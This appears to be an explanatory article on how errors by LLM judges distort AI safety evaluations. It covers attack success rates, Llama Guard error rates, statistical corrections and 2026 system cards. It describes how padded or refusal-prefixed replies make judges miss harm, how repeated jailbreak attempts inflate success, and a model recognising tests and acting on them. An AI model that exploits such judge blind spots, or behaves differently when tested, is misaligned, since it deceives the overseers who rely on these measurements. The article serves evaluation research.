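Suppose that chatbot A answers plainly, while chatbot B surrounds each answer with friendly background and general advice. Both give harmful replies 10 percent of the time. If B's habit affects Llama Guard 3 as the added text did, A's measured rate is 20.4 percent and B's is 10.8 percent. B would have to give harmful replies 24 percent of the time to match A's measured rate.

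Correcting both rates with the error rates for plain replies makes the comparison worse. The true gap is zero, but the formula divides the measured gap by 0.84, which increases it from 9.6 to 11.4 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. LLM judges marked two models' answers to exam questions, which could also be checked against an answer key. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points, which made the wrong ranking look more certain.

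Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = 1 − FNR − FPR, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Llama Guard 3 is much better, at 0.84 and 0.68 in the worked example, so a safety comparison that uses it should have a smaller error. But in mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been chance, and the shared correction still gave a gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3. Similar values of J therefore do not justify using one set of error rates for two models.

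### Can attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately.

Comparing an attack that gets hundreds of attempts with one that gets a single attempt breaks the first condition. To test the effect of repetition alone, the researchers also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that makes its replies more varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for its best attack on the same chatbot. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

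For the second condition, they give an example in which two chatbots each comply with half of the harmful requests and the judge is right about 80 percent of each one's replies, yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. These rates would result if the judge missed 24 percent of the first chatbot's harmful replies and flagged 16 percent of its safe ones, but missed 10 percent and flagged 30 percent for the second. Equal accuracy therefore does not make a comparison fair. They also cite a case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based program put an attack's success rate at 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64 and 36 percent.

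Even a perfect judge can't produce a meaningful safety rate if the test requests are harmless. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

The original argument is that mismatched definitions and judge error invalidate "many" conclusions, and it does not apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of harmful behaviour. Zhou and colleagues summarise it more broadly, as a claim that judge error invalidates most comparisons between papers.

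A large difference between two chatbots' measured rates can still show which is less safe, even when the judge makes errors. Suppose a judge's false negative rate is between 0.04 and 0.28 and its false positive rate between 0.04 and 0.12, as in the Llama Guard example. A measured rate of 60 percent then implies a true rate between 57 and 82 percent, and a measured 15 percent implies one between 4 and 16 percent. The ranges don't overlap, so the first chatbot is less safe. This reasoning works for large gaps and reasonably accurate judges, but not for the small gaps common between competing models or for judges near chance, like those in the coin-flip audit. It also requires knowing the range of error rates for the attacks and chatbots in question, which Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report.

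Another reply is to correct the rates statistically, as Chouldechova and colleagues themselves recommend when the judge's errors differ between chatbots. Fiedler's results suggest that the correction needs separate human labels for each chatbot, and that even these may not be enough if the judge is poor. In his biology case, the same formula with separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

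### Consequences for release, comparison and monitoring

False alarms raise the measured rate of harmful replies and make improvements look smaller. With Llama Guard 3's error rates for replies as written, a chatbot that never gave a harmful reply would still have a measured rate of 12 percent. If a developer halved the true rate from 10 to 5 percent, the measured rate would fall only from 20.4 to 16.2 percent. The problem is worst in tests with abusive users if the judge marks the chatbot down for what the user wrote, as GPT-4 seems to have done in the counselling study. A chatbot that stays calm and helpful under provocation then gets little credit, and the developer may delay releasing a good version or retrain it to avoid behaviour that was fine.

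The measured rate leaves out harmful responses that the judge misses. If the developer releases only chatbots with a measured rate below 15 percent, B passes and A fails, although they are equally safe. If the developer also uses this score to choose between training runs, B's padded style will spread, and the judge will miss more harm in each new version.

When a judge monitors a chatbot in live use, harm is usually much rarer than in a test, so false alarms make up nearly all of the measured harm rate. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful and Llama Guard 3 has the same error rates as for the original replies. The measured rate is 12.08 percent, and if harm doubles, it rises only to 12.17 percent. If the replies also become padded, the measured rate falls to 4.1 percent, and the chatbot would appear much safer to the developer even though harm had doubled.

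### Labelling a sample of the test itself

Prediction-powered inference does not assume that error rates carry over from one data set to another. The developer draws a random sample of the replies in the test, has people label them, and adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between the human and machine labels. For chatbot B, the judge's rate is 0.8 points too high, so the estimate becomes 10.8 − 0.8, or 10 percent. For A, it is 20.4 − 10.4, also 10 percent. Any adversarial material in the test can also appear in the sample, so the adjustment reflects its effect on the judge.

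A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. It worked best of the methods Fiedler compared, and in the biology case it correctly ranked Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8.

The judge saves only a limited amount of human labeling. If people label 400 random replies from chatbot A, their labels alone give an estimate of 10 percent, plus or minus 2.9 points. Using PPI++ to add the judge's verdicts on a very large number of other replies narrows the margin to about 2.3 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested their own correction with seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human preferences between chatbot replies. For every judge, the corrected estimate was less precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, the correction with GPT-4.1-mini as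 the judge was more precise than human labels alone.

A random sample may still contain too few of the rare kinds of replies, such as replies to abusive users, so the developer also needs a separate sample for each kind of adversarial input.

### What a sound report would contain

The most useful addition to a safety report would be the judge's false negative and false positive rates, with confidence intervals, for each chatbot and each kind of adversarial input. A reader could then check the correction and see whether the judge makes errors at different rates for different chatbots. Overall agreement with people can't replace these rates, because in the worked example it rose even though misses increased sevenfold.

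Measuring the false negative rate takes a lot of human labeling because only harmful replies count towards it. If the rate is about 10 percent, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes around 140 harmful replies. If one reply in ten is harmful, people would have to read about 1,400 randomly chosen replies to find that many.

Flip rates are a supplement that takes less work, since a developer can add wrappers to harmful replies that people have already labelled. A flip rate also shows how much the false negative rate could rise. In the wrapper experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini missed 9 of 300 harmful replies as written and 65 when a refusal was added in front, so its false negative rate rose from 3 to 22 percent. The higher figure applies only if every harmful reply starts with a refusal, so the developer should also report how often the chatbot's harmful replies do.

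Developers should repeat the conversations to show how much the chatbot varies, and score each conversation more than once to measure how much the judge varies. Repeat runs can't replace human labels, because they don't remove consistent bias.

Fiedler's checklist also includes stating whether the reported rates are raw or corrected, and whether one set of evaluator error rates was used for all the chatbots. If J is low or differs between chatbots, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

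### Official guidance and system cards in 2026

Government guidance now includes several of these steps, but mostly for capability tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends validating LLM judges "against human judgements on a representative sample", running several trials per item, reporting uncertainty and keeping the judge's logs. It also suggests measuring agreement between raters and using prediction-powered inference.

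This is good advice, but the guidance excludes red-teaming, safeguard tests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the tests where adversarial material matters most. It also doesn't recommend reporting false negative and false positive rates separately, and a sample that represents the whole test may contain very little adversarial material.

US guidance has a similar focus. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, it used statistical models to measure uncertainty in the scores of 22 language models. The three benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so the analysis did not need to account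 for errors by an LLM judge.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. Such a claim compares two chatbots, so the judge's error rates for both of them matter.

System cards, which companies publish with new models, contain many such comparisons. In the card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reported that the model behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn safety tests and gave fewer failed and borderline responses in a new set of conversations about elections. It also noted that Opus 5's responses were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. Length and framing can change a judge's error rates, so if a language model did the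 grading, similar scores would not prove that the two models are equally safe. Human labels for a sample of each model's conversations would settle whether they are.

Judges also need to be revalidated when the tests change. Anthropic updated its multi-turn evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) to keep up with changing adversarial behaviour. The update makes the tests more relevant, but a judge validated on the old conversations may make different errors on the new ones.

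False alarms add up over a long conversation, as they do over repeated attempts at one request. A company that counts a conversation as failed after a single flag therefore needs to validate the judge on whole conversations.

A model's results can differ between kinds of test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. The difference may be real, or the grading may miss more undesirable responses in long conversations. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming. These requests are a better test than artificial ones, but the comparison depends on grading both models' replies equally accurately.

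OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to any judge's finding of no harm.

System cards also use judges to produce figures other than unsafe rates. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses one from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card. A judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model recognised a test and acted on it, and 43 percent scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema finds the wording confusing and the disclosure incomplete. The measured-rate formula applies here too, with "scored 6 or higher" in place of "unsafe", so the seven-point rise could come from the model or from a judge that more readily gives high scores to the way Mythos 5.2 reasons.
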